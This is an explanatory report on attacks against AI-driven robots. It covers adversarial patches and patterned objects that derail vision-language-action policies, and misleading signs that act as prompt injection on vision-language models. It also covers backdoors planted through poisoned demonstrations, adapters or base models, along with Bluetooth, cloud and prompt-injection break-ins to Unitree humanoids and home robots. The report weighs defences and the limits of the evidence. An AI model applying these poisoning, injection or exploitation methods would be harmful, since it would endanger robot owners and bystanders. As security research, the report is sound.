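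The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When the team moved the optimised patches to three other spots on the table, FastWAM's success rate rose to between 73 and 86%, higher than with a random patch beneath the object. Losing a third of its success to a random coloured square is also an ordinary reliability problem, since a magazine or a patterned tablecloth might have the same effect.

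All of these figures come from simulations. Liu and colleagues also printed both patches and report that the patches disrupted a real robot, but they describe the test's setup and results only in the supplementary material.

### Natural-looking pictures, brief observation and a patterned ball

Many optimised patches look like coloured static, which a resident might notice and remove. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made less conspicuous patches with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to produce pictures by removing noise step by step. Their method, DURA, adds some noise to an ordinary picture and uses the diffusion model to remove it. At each step, DURA adjusts the picture towards one that makes the robot perform a chosen action, while also pulling it back towards the original. The finished patch still has recognisable content. The team judged how natural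 it looked with six automatic image measures but did not test whether people would notice it.

Han and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 86% for black-box patches on OpenVLA in simulation. This rate counts every failed task, including those that would have failed anyway. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of trials with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place, so optimising the patch accounts for about 46 percentage points of the 86%. The evidence is clearer for π0-fast, which failed 14.5% of trials with no patch, 20.8% with the ordinary picture and all of them with DURA. The paper's "physical" results also come from simulated trials, using patches optimised on a model trained on real-world recordings.

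The black-box version of DURA uses only the actions that the model outputs, but its search took about 200,000 queries per patch. Someone with a copy of the model or unrestricted access to it could run that many queries, but a guest who can only watch the robot at work could not.

Wang and colleagues limited the attacker differently, letting it see only the opening frames of a task before designing a single patch for the rest. On average, OpenVLA failed 59% of simulated trials with patches designed from 10 frames and 81% with patches designed from 30. Designing a patch took less than a minute on one high-end processor. But the attacker needs the model's internal attention values, which show how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each part of the image. The method uses them to place the patch where attention is strongest. Someone who can only watch the robot could not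 do this unless the model's weights were public.

The team also tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres wide and facing the camera, on a real arm running OpenVLA. In 50 trials per condition, success fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. The experiment had no unoptimised patch for comparison, so distraction may explain some of the loss. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a random patch reduced success by only 33 points on average for the most distractible policy in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

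Yang and colleagues put their pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, which could pass for a toy. They placed it at random spots in the workspace of a simulated two-armed robot that performed 13 tasks, such as opening a laptop and shaking a bottle. The robot ran either π0 or RDT, another VLA. The paper reports that the ball reduced success rates by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. On a tidy table, for example, π0's success rate roughly halved, from about 75% to 36%.

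On cluttered tables with changing lights, both models succeeded in only about 2% of trials with the ball in view. Yang and colleagues conclude that complex scenes greatly amplify the attack. But the models succeeded only about a third of the time in these scenes even without the ball, so the ball lowered their success rates by slightly fewer percentage points than on the tidy table. Clutter and lighting alone lowered π0's success rate by about 40 points, as much as the ball did on a tidy table. A plain ball might therefore also have caused some of the drop, but the team reports no test with one.

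The ball also cut success rates on a real two-armed robot in five of the tasks, from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. These drops are about four fifths as large as those in simulation, which suggests that the pattern still worked fairly well once manufactured and placed under real lighting. In simulation, the ball had less effect when it was visible to only one camera, lowering success by 14 to 19 percentage points.

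### Signs that a robot reads

Someone who can speak or type to a language-driven robot can sometimes mislead it through the wording of an instruction alone. Written words in the robot's surroundings can also mislead it, because many robots now use large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A conventional controller can then carry out the answer, such as "stop" or "turn left".

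Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI* why signs can mislead such a model. One part converts the camera image into numbers, another converts the operator's instruction into numbers of the same kind, and a language model processes both together. The design has no reliable way to separate the operator's words from words that happen to be in view. Removing all text from the images would be a crude solution, since a vehicle may need to read a sign held up by a road worker.

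The team, based mainly at UC Santa Cruz, tested four applications:

- a simulated drone that has to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing,
- a driving system that answers questions about real photographs taken from a car,
- a simulated drone that searches for a particular police car,
- a small robotic car in a corridor, with another vehicle blocking its way.

An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker had chosen, such as an instruction for the small car to proceed. The team tested the attack on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller open model. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer with and without a sign, on images the team had not used to design the signs.

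| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Search for a police car | 0% → 91% | 15% → 66.5% |
| Driving photographs | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside the route | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the signs than InternVL, even though it was more reliable without them. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading text. If they are right, a more capable model is not automatically safer, although models newer than GPT-4o may be less likely to follow misleading signs. On the driving photographs, the signs affected InternVL much less than the 51.3% figure implies, because it gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases even without a sign.

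The comparison without a sign does not rule out distraction, because the team removed the sign altogether instead of leaving a blank one. A further experiment on the landing task helps by varying the words and colours. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 6.3% of cases when the sign had badly chosen words in optimised colours. This rose to 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and to 72.75% with well-chosen words in optimised colours. The words therefore mattered, but so did their appearance. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that the team is still trying to understand why.

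Designing a sign for several views also helped it work on new images, for the same reason as with patches. When the team fitted each landing sign to a single image, the signs worked on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. A sign fitted to a whole set of images worked on 73% of those images and 71% of new ones.

In its explanation, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the sign in front of the small car and noted that driving forward could cause a collision. It still concluded from the sign that going forward was safe. Such explanations do not necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer. If this one does, the model could be misled just by accepting the sign's text as true, without mistaking the sign for an order from its operator.

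Most of these tests measured a model's answers to still images. Even the small car's published rates come from photographs taken by its camera, so they count wrong commands rather than crashes. The exception is a closed-loop test of the landing drone in a simulated city. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the other roof marking it as safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs, even as its height, viewing angle and lighting changed.

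The attacker in this study does not need access to the model's internals, but knows the robot's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. The attacker must also be able to test signs on the same model beforehand. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so passers-by might not understand a sign that the robot follows.

None of the four tests involved a household robot, but *Not What You Asked For* (2026) covers that setting. Text in the scene can also do harm without changing the model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines words that make a model reason for too long, and a late answer could be dangerous if the robot is already moving.

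### What the attacker can choose

Researchers have shown most clearly that an attacker can make a robot fail at its task, including on physical robot arms. They have weaker evidence that an attacker can choose how the robot fails, which would usually be more useful to the attacker.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could choose which object the robot mishandles. In six simulated tasks with two objects to move, they shifted the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second without changing its pattern. Across the five policies, only 10 of 300 trials succeeded with the RMS patch and 7 with the cosine patch. The robot still handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failures with the RMS patch and 90% of those with the cosine patch. Moving the patch therefore seems to change which object the robot mishandles. However, the team reports no results for a random patch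 in this test, and the second object probably comes later in the task, when errors have had more time to build up.

None of these patch experiments demonstrated that an attacker could make a robot pick up a wrong object of the attacker's choice. The closest result comes from the drone that searched for a police car. In simulated images, the attackers put the police department's name on an ordinary sports car, and the model identified that car as the target. The published success rates measure how often the model made this identification, not how often the drone pursued the wrong car.

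DURA provides the best evidence that a patch can make a robot's model produce an action the attacker chose. Han and colleagues tried to make OpenVLA stand still in simulation. Without a patch, 25% of its actions matched that target, compared with 67.3% with a black-box patch and 82% with a white-box patch. Because the baseline trials had no patch at all, this comparison can't show whether the pattern caused the freezing, as Han and colleagues argue, or whether any patch would have had the same effect.

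They also tried a printed patch on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when someone took it away, and stopped again when it returned. In other runs, a patch made the arm wrongly move forward. This shows that a patch can control a real arm, but the team tested only one task and doesn't report the number of trials. None of these experiments tried to steer an arm towards a person.

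## Can a robot's model be sabotaged before it is installed?

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor in it, rather than having to fool an honestly trained model with a patch. The backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, such as a certain mug on the table or an odd word in a request. The trade publication The Robot Report traces the idea of such backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 experiment in which a subtle pattern made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

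In a robot, the hidden behaviour can be a whole sequence of movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) argues that backdoors work better than patches for an attacker who wants a particular movement, because a backdoor can add an action the model could not perform before.

### Demonstrations, add-ons and base models

Each demonstration in a VLA's training data combines camera images, an instruction and the correct movements. If *ρ* is the share of demonstrations that an attacker has poisoned, ordinary training minimises the average error

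*E = (1 − ρ) · E(clean) + ρ · E(poisoned)*

A poisoned demonstration pairs the trigger with the movements the attacker wants. Because the trigger appears in no other demonstration, the model can learn to fit both the normal and the poisoned demonstrations by making the attacker's chosen movements when the trigger is present and moving normally otherwise.

The simplest way to sabotage a robot's model before it is installed is to contribute bad recordings to a shared data set. For *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) recorded 400 demonstrations of a small arm placing a Lego brick on a black square and kept 320 for training. They added one or three altered copies in which the instruction contained a made-up word and the arm went to a fixed position and stayed there. Then they fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open model, on the mixture.

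A second way to sabotage a model is through an add-on. Developers often adapt a large model by leaving it unchanged and training a small file of extra numbers that steers it. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) hid a backdoor in such a file without altering the underlying language model, which served as a household robot's task planner and turned requests into lists of steps.

A third way is to sabotage the base model that a developer downloads or pays someone else to train. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) did this in *BadVLA*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They first trained the part of a VLA that processes images so that adding the trigger to a scene greatly changed the internal numbers it produced. They then froze that part and trained the rest on clean data only. The rest never learned to handle the changed numbers, so the arm drifted off course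 when the trigger appeared.

### Why acceptance tests miss a trigger

Suppose a buyer tests a robot in *n* independent trials, and a share *q* of all such trials would contain the trigger by chance. The probability that the buyer never meets it is

*P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ*

If the trigger is an unusual object that appears in one trial in 100,000, a test of 1,000 trials has a 99% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester would need about 300,000 trials, or 104 days of non-stop testing at 30 seconds each. Even then, the tester might see only one failure, which would be hard to notice in a model like smolVLA that fails half its ordinary trials.

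Ordinary performance also does little to reveal a backdoor. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a clean and a backdoored model on a real robot arm. Without the trigger, the clean model completed 50 of 80 trials and the backdoored one completed 48. Al Nahian and colleagues ran their planners' output in a household simulator, where the backdoored planners did slightly better on average than the clean ones.

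### Success with and without the trigger

The table compares the four experiments. The percentages are task success rates unless the table says otherwise.

| Experiment | Data poisoned | Models | Without trigger | With trigger | Real-robot trials of the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No fixed share; attacker runs the training | OpenVLA; SpatialVLA | 93–100%; 70% | 0–5%; 0% | None |
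| Al Nahian and colleagues | 10% for each trigger word | Seven language models | 99.4–100% free of harmful steps | 97.3–100% of harmful steps produced | Demonstration, no count given |
| Bühler and Schutera | 0.9% (3 of 323 recordings) | smolVLA | About 50% | 0% | 120 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 | 72–93% simulated; 60% real | Attacker's task: 75–80% simulated, 57.5% real | 160 |

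With three poisoned recordings in its training data, Bühler and Schutera's arm failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the trigger word. It failed wherever the word appeared in the instruction, although the word had always come first in training. With one poisoned recording, the arm succeeded in 6 of 90 trials (7%). The trigger word also lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate, from 50% to 28% (25 of 90 trials), so the single recording explains only the further drop from 28% to 7%.

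Huang and colleagues set the harder goal of making the arm ignore its instruction whenever a blue cup was on the table, and instead pick up the cup and put it on a plate. The arm did this in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72. Without the cup, the same model failed 32 of 80 trials, so the cup raised the failure rate from 40% to 90%. None of the patch experiments gives evidence this strong that an attacker can choose what a real arm does, although moving a cup is harmless.

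*MuTRAP* drew press attention when the team presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a "near-100% success rate across various robot models". That is close to the paper's figure, which measures the written plans of seven language models, not the movements of robots. The main harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), and Al Nahian and colleagues gave a third of a point for each. Incomplete plans could therefore add to the score, but there were few of them. In the weakest case, 2.7% of the steps were missing, so at least 92% of the plans contained all three.

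There is much less evidence from physical robots. The robot tested was a single arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand in front of it. When someone asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger word, it put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and used it on the hand. The paper does not give the number of trials, and the project's page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows one harmful run and one ordinary run on the real robot. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would.

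The planner also wrote "cut hand" before the arm moved, so a rule could have rejected that step. A VLA with a backdoor moves the arm without first writing out a step that a rule could check.

### What the attacker must control

An attack that poisons little data can still require extensive access to the model. Huang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations, but their attacker also has the model's weights, uses them to optimise the trigger object's surface, size and position, and runs the fine-tuning. They also tested two older attacks that simply mix 1% of poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training. On average, these completed the attacker's task in only 8 to 18% of simulated trials, depending on the attack and the model, but made the robot fail its original task in 70 to 94%. Someone who can only contribute recordings can therefore probably make a robot fail its task when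 the trigger appears, but needs control of the training to choose reliably what it does instead.

Poisoning a robot's training data can fail partly because clean demonstrations dominate the training. In ordinary training on the mixture, Huang and colleagues found that the changes that would have reduced error on clean data conflicted with those that would have reduced error on poisoned data 68% of the time. Chen, Long and colleagues call this "gradient interference" in *ATAAT* and consider it a core reason why traditional backdoor attacks fail on vision-language-action models (VLAs). When Zhou and colleagues tried plain data poisoning, their model failed every task even without the trigger. They had paired the trigger with random movements, while Bühler and Schutera used a single fixed position, which is easier to learn and may explain why so little poisoned data was enough.

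Bühler and Schutera describe LeRobot, an open platform whose community collection contained 481 data sets with about 22,900 recordings. One per cent of that is roughly 230 recordings, which an attacker could easily produce by editing existing ones, without owning a robot. They say it is an open question whether the attack would work at that scale. Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the training data grow, which would make a large pool easier to poison. However, Bühler and Schutera's poisoned recordings came from the same arm, cameras and task as the clean ones, and a stranger's contributions would match a particular robot less well.

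Compromising a base model takes more effort, but one success could reach many machines. Zhou and colleagues note that developers frequently fine-tune openly released VLAs for their own applications. The attacker would have to publish a model that others trust, break into a trusted publisher's account, or work for a company that trains models for customers.

In every case, someone must also deliver the trigger once the robot is in use. A visitor could say the word or put the object on the table, and the inaudible speech attacks on microphones might also work. A common trigger, such as the red mug that Zhou and colleagues used in simulation, doesn't require a visit because the owner may set it off by accident. However, the owner is then also more likely to notice the fault.

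A patient hobbyist therefore seems well able to sabotage a robot's model through shared recordings. Making many robots perform a specific harmful act would take a much better placed attacker. None of these four papers reports a case outside the laboratory.

### Provenance records and signed weights

A provenance record states who made each demonstration, which robot they used, and any later changes. Bühler and Schutera argue that open-source robotics should make provenance a priority, but they did not test it as a defence. With a record, a developer can leave out unknown contributors and, if a batch turns out to be bad, find every model trained on it, but can't verify that a contributor is honest.

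Inspecting the recordings could also help. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned recordings repeat a single still image while the commanded position never changes, so a short program could find them. Huang and colleagues' poisoned recordings look more natural, but the arm's actions don't match the instruction, which an attentive reviewer would notice.

A reviewer who checks only a random sample of recordings may miss the poisoned ones if there are few of them. If 1% of a collection is poisoned, a reviewer who watches 300 random recordings has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned recording. If an attack needed only three poisoned recordings among LeRobot's 22,900, the same reviewer would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

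A cryptographic signature on a model's weights proves who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker from substituting a tampered copy, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor introduced during training, before the file was signed. The signature also has to cover add-ons. In *MuTRAP*, the backdoor is in the robot's small add-on file, so a signature on the untouched language model on the server would still be valid. Huang and colleagues merged their add-on into the model's weights, leaving no separate file to inspect or remove.

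### Retraining on clean data

Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data works poorly as a remedy. Huang and colleagues trained a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT for 5,000 further steps on clean data. The attacker's task still succeeded in 73.4% of triggered trials, down from 86.4%, while the model's ordinary success rate fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. The trigger never appears in clean data, so the training does not directly penalise the model's response to it.

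Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each of four backdoored models on the three Libero suites it had not been trained for. Calculating back from their published figures implies that, in all 12 cases, the robot almost never completed a task when the trigger was present. Their "attack success rate" fell as low as 71% in one case, but their formula also lowers that rate when the model does worse without the trigger, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the defence worked. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, INFUSE, that also persists after clean fine-tuning.

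Developers can avoid the problem by retraining from a base model and data they trust, but they then have to discard the suspect model and pay for training again.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can search for a backdoor's trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. Al Nahian and colleagues expect that using many trigger words makes a backdoor harder to find, because existing searches assume a single one, but their measurements give some reason for optimism. In a model with ten trigger words picked by the older method, other words also set off the harmful plan in 71.6% of tests. Their optimised triggers lowered this to 2.5%, which they present as a gain in stealth. Yet if that rate holds for odd words in general, a tester who adds an odd word to each of 120 requests has a 95% chance of seeing a harmful plan. This method works only if inputs other than the trigger also set off the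 backdoor, and a better-made backdoor might not respond to them.

A backdoor may also be detectable inside the model. Zhou and colleagues compared the numbers the model computes internally for scenes with and without the trigger. Their similarity, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.98 before the attack and 0.21 after it. A tester with the weights could place many objects in view and look for a shift of that size, but would still have to try the trigger object or something close to it.

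Other defences look for the trigger while the robot works. The crudest, compressing or blurring the camera image, failed. Huang and colleagues' attack kept at least 84% of its success under either treatment, and Zhou and colleagues' attack survived heavy compression. Fu and colleagues look for a small region of the image that draws the model's attention, then check whether covering it returns the model's internal activity to normal. They report this pattern in models poisoned with *BadVLA* and in models poisoned with INFUSE. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sign in models that answer questions about pictures. The trigger drew attention away from the text, and removing the suspicious parts of the image neutralised it.

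*TMT* (2026) is designed to detect backdoors on tasks the detector has not seen and to purify the model. Preliminary simulated results suggest that purifying a model need not ruin it, since models purified of three different backdoors still completed 92 to 95% of Libero's long tasks on ordinary inputs.

Defences that examine only the image can't catch a spoken trigger like Bühler and Schutera's. *State Backdoor* (2026) places its trigger in the robot's state, such as the recorded positions of the arm, so neither the camera image nor the instruction would look unusual.

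## What can an attacker do over a wireless link or a cloud account?

False LiDAR echoes, printed patches and backdoors corrupt what a robot senses or how its model responds. An attacker who takes over the computer that drives the motors needs none of these and can replace the movements the policy chose, so even a model that resists every patch would not stop the attack.

Attackers usually get in through an ordinary software flaw of the kind also found in routers and phones. For example, a program might skip a password check or run text sent by a stranger as a command. The most serious result is root access, which gives the attacker control of everything on the computer. Researchers usually report a flaw to the manufacturer and register it under a CVE number, a shared identifier for that flaw.

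An attacker with root access to a humanoid robot would probably still rely on the manufacturer's own functions, such as walking forward or raising an arm, because keeping the robot upright takes a sophisticated control program. Those functions could be enough to knock someone over.

### A seven-layer model of humanoid security

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici of Ben-Gurion University, in their *SoK* on humanoid security, narrowed 530 papers down to 89. They identified 39 attacks and 35 defences in these papers and sorted them into seven layers:

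- physical: the motors and mechanical structure,
- sensing and perception: the conversion of physical signals into data about the surroundings,
- data processing: computation and the real-time control loops,
- middleware: the messages that programs exchange,
- decision-making: planning and reasoning,
- application: software for particular tasks,
- social interface: the robot's dealings with people.

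Sensor spoofing targets the second layer, while patches and backdoors mostly target decision-making. Break-ins to commercial robots tend to start in the middleware, an application or the social interface and end in data processing, where motion control runs. Only a few of the 89 papers examined attacks that cross layers or subsystems, so the research covers such break-ins poorly.

The seven layers do not include the manufacturer's cloud service, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate layer. This is a gap because the flaws that exposed the most robots were in cloud services.

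The review also scores three humanoids (Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit) between 39.9% and 79.5%. The scores come from weighing known attacks against known defences in a matrix, so a high score doesn't mean that the robot has withstood a real attack.

### Unitree's robots, from UniPwn to UniBLEed

Researchers have repeatedly broken into robots made by Unitree, one of the two companies that ship most of the world's humanoids. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes an undocumented remote-access service that researchers found in 2025 in the Go1, an older four-legged model. The service could let an outsider view the camera feed of any Go1 that was online, and control the robot if its owner had kept the default password.

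On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of four flaws in how newer Unitree robots join a Wi-Fi network. The owner's phone sends the network details to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, the robots used secret keys built into their software, had a login check that was trivial to bypass, and did not screen the details they received for hidden commands. An attacker within radio range could therefore gain root access. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official entry for one of the flaws, traces it to firmware that the G1 and H1 humanoids share with the four-legged Go2 and B2.

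Makris and Finisterre also called the flaw wormable, meaning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help (IEEE RAS, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*). Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes UniPwn as one of the first public exploits to affect a robot maker's entire product line. The researchers said they had emailed Unitree several times and seen "no meaningful engagement", according to PC Gamer's *Horrible news exploit found in humanoid robots*.

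Around the same time, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the robot security company Alias Robotics led an audit of the G1. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that his team also found a way to gain control through the Bluetooth setup. The robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, adds that the data potentially included audio, video and maps. That is a much more serious claim, but "potentially" leaves it unclear whether anyone saw a recording leave the robot.

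The audit team also argued that an attacker could install an AI agent on the G1 to explore and attack the computer network around it. The robot may move normally throughout such an attack. Piacente writes that Unitree stopped replying to the team after an initial exchange.

Researchers have also broken into robots using speech. Recorded Future reports that demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, indicated that spoken commands and short-range wireless attacks could both hijack a robot and then reach others nearby, including ones not in active use. In a talk for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described how an attack on the AI agent in Unitree's robots can lead to root access. They used prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. Misleading signs exploit the same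 weakness but change only the robot's next decision, whereas this attack gave the researchers control of its computer.

Qu and his colleagues also report a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. If they are right, an attacker would not have needed to be near the robot.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) describes two more flaws, this time in the Go2. Laflamme and a fellow researcher spent seven days attacking a robot they had bought themselves. One flaw, in the middleware, let an outsider run code on the robot as root without logging in. The other was in the phone app, where altering the stored building blocks of a preprogrammed action also let an attacker run code as root. In both cases, the code ran when someone pressed a certain combination of buttons on the robot's controller, so an attacker could plant it in advance.

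Olivier Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. UniBLEed consists of two flaws, each of which can give an attacker root access to the computer that controls the motors, camera and speakers. An attacker can exploit the first, CVE-2026-76639, through a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). An attack using the second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth.

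Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) explains how the Bluetooth attack worked. The robot answered a first message from any nearby device but required a secret key for anything further. The most important mistake was in Unitree's cloud service, which supplied that key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, but he needed further flaws to get root access.

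Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. *CVE-2026-76640* (INCIBE, 2026), an entry by Spain's national cyber security agency, covers only the G1 EDU, the version for education and research, with firmware up to 1.5.2. This evidence is narrower than the claim in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) that the attack worked on "any G1 within Bluetooth range".

Unitree responded much better this time, adding the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. He praised its security team. An attacker now needs access to the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. The robots themselves took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware version fixed either flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that version 1.5.5.0,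 released on 1 September, is said to block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this himself.

VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth flaw an official severity score of 7.7 out of 10. The score is based on a severe loss of control over the robot and no effect on anything beyond it, so it leaves out the risk of injury to people nearby.

### How far a robot worm could spread

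Laflamme also showed that one infected G1 could attack another automatically, but he tested this on only two robots in the same room. Let *n* be the average number of vulnerable robots that come within Bluetooth range of an infected one before someone repairs it, and *s* the chance that an attempt to infect one succeeds. Each infected robot then infects, on average,

*R = n · s*

others. An outbreak grows only if *R* is greater than 1. The test with two robots shows that *s* is above zero when the robots are close together, but it provides no information about *n*. In a home with one humanoid and none next door, *n* is close to zero. It could be 20 or more in a laboratory, a rental depot or a trade fair, and infection would then spread even if only one attempt in ten succeeded. The July fix probably lowered *s* sharply, because an infected robot can no longer simply request its neighbour's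 key from the cloud.

There appears to be no public report of a criminal using any of these flaws against a humanoid or of anyone being hurt. In 2025, the humanoid *SoK* found no major documented attack on humanoids. Unitree's robots have received most of the scrutiny, but other robots have similar flaws. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, had an administration page that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open without a password. An intruder could watch through the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an INCIBE advisory listed no fix for this flaw or two related ones.

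### Home robots reached through the cloud

The app for a robot vacuum usually sends commands to the manufacturer's server, which passes them to the vacuum. The server has to check who sent each command and whether that person owns the vacuum. If it omits the second check, any customer may be able to control other customers' vacuums. This kind of flaw can expose a whole fleet to an attacker in another country, whereas a Bluetooth attacker has to be nearby.

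For three such cases, the table lists separately what researchers demonstrated, what the flaw would have allowed, and what harm is known to have followed.

| Robots | Access shown | Access possible | Harm known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuums | Data from 6,700 to 7,000 vacuums; one journalist's vacuum located and its floor plan retrieved | Live camera, sound and remote control across those vacuums | No criminal use reported |
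| Shark vacuums | Remote control of a second vacuum the researcher had bought | Other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region | No public evidence of criminal use |
| Energize Lab's Eiliko toys | 13 million conversations; one reporter's toy altered | Changes to all 68,000 toys at once, according to the researcher | Private conversations exposed; no wider tampering reported |

In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. The Guardian's *The Accidental Hacker* reports that DJI's server also gave him access to vacuums in 24 countries. This is probably the case involving about 7,000 home robots that the US government cites in its import restriction. When a journalist gave him the serial number of a Romo, Azdoufal could see within minutes that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. According to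 SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, DJI was working on a fix before the flaw became public and apparently paid him $30,000. Some concerns remained after the fix, including access to video without a security PIN.

Each Shark vacuum identified itself to the cloud with a digital certificate that carried far too many permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum and used it to command another. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also obtain the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He watched one cloud region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of them belonging to devices that sent a reply associated with the command feature. The second figure roughly indicates how many vacuums might have been within reach. Modern Robotics & A.I.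 stresses that it is not a count of hacked vacuums, and tokay0 took control only of his own.

The researcher records the flaw as fixed on 20 July 2026. Shark made the change in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. A central server makes a flaw more dangerous but can also make it much quicker to repair. A flaw in a robot's own Bluetooth software remains on each robot until that robot receives new firmware.

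Energize Lab's Eiliko is a talking companion toy, so the danger comes from what it hears and says. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports an investigation by The Verge in which Azdoufal gained access to conversations from what seemed to be every active toy. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

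Azdoufal then remotely changed the toy's memory and how its language model responded. The toy told the reporter that her parents had died in a car accident and, in a later test, gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards still worked, since the altered toy still warned against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal demonstrated the changes on one toy, so his claim that an attacker could alter all 68,000 at once is plausible but untested. Energize Lab did not answer questions about the exposure.

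A real attacker has turned home robots against their owners at least once. Recorded Future mentions an incident in which a remote hacker made Ecovacs vacuums shout obscenities and racial slurs through their loudspeakers. The hacker did not need to be near the vacuums or to fool a model.

### What a count of flaws can and cannot show

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s summary of the database's first analysis, 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

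Only 255 of the records, at most 22% of the total, are specific to robots, so the headline figure is weaker evidence about robots than it seems. Among those 255, an attacker could exploit 167 vulnerabilities over a network without logging in or waiting for a user to act. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, though it did not prove this with attacks. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.

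A flaw may have been fixed even if nobody has confirmed it. For example, a firmware update reportedly blocks the UniBLEed attack, but the attack's discoverer has not tested the update. A fix also has no effect on a robot whose owner never installs it. The forum post *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, about an earlier project, explains that CVE entries themselves contain no information on risk, impact or fixes. Anyone who builds a database on them has to find that information elsewhere or make a judgement.

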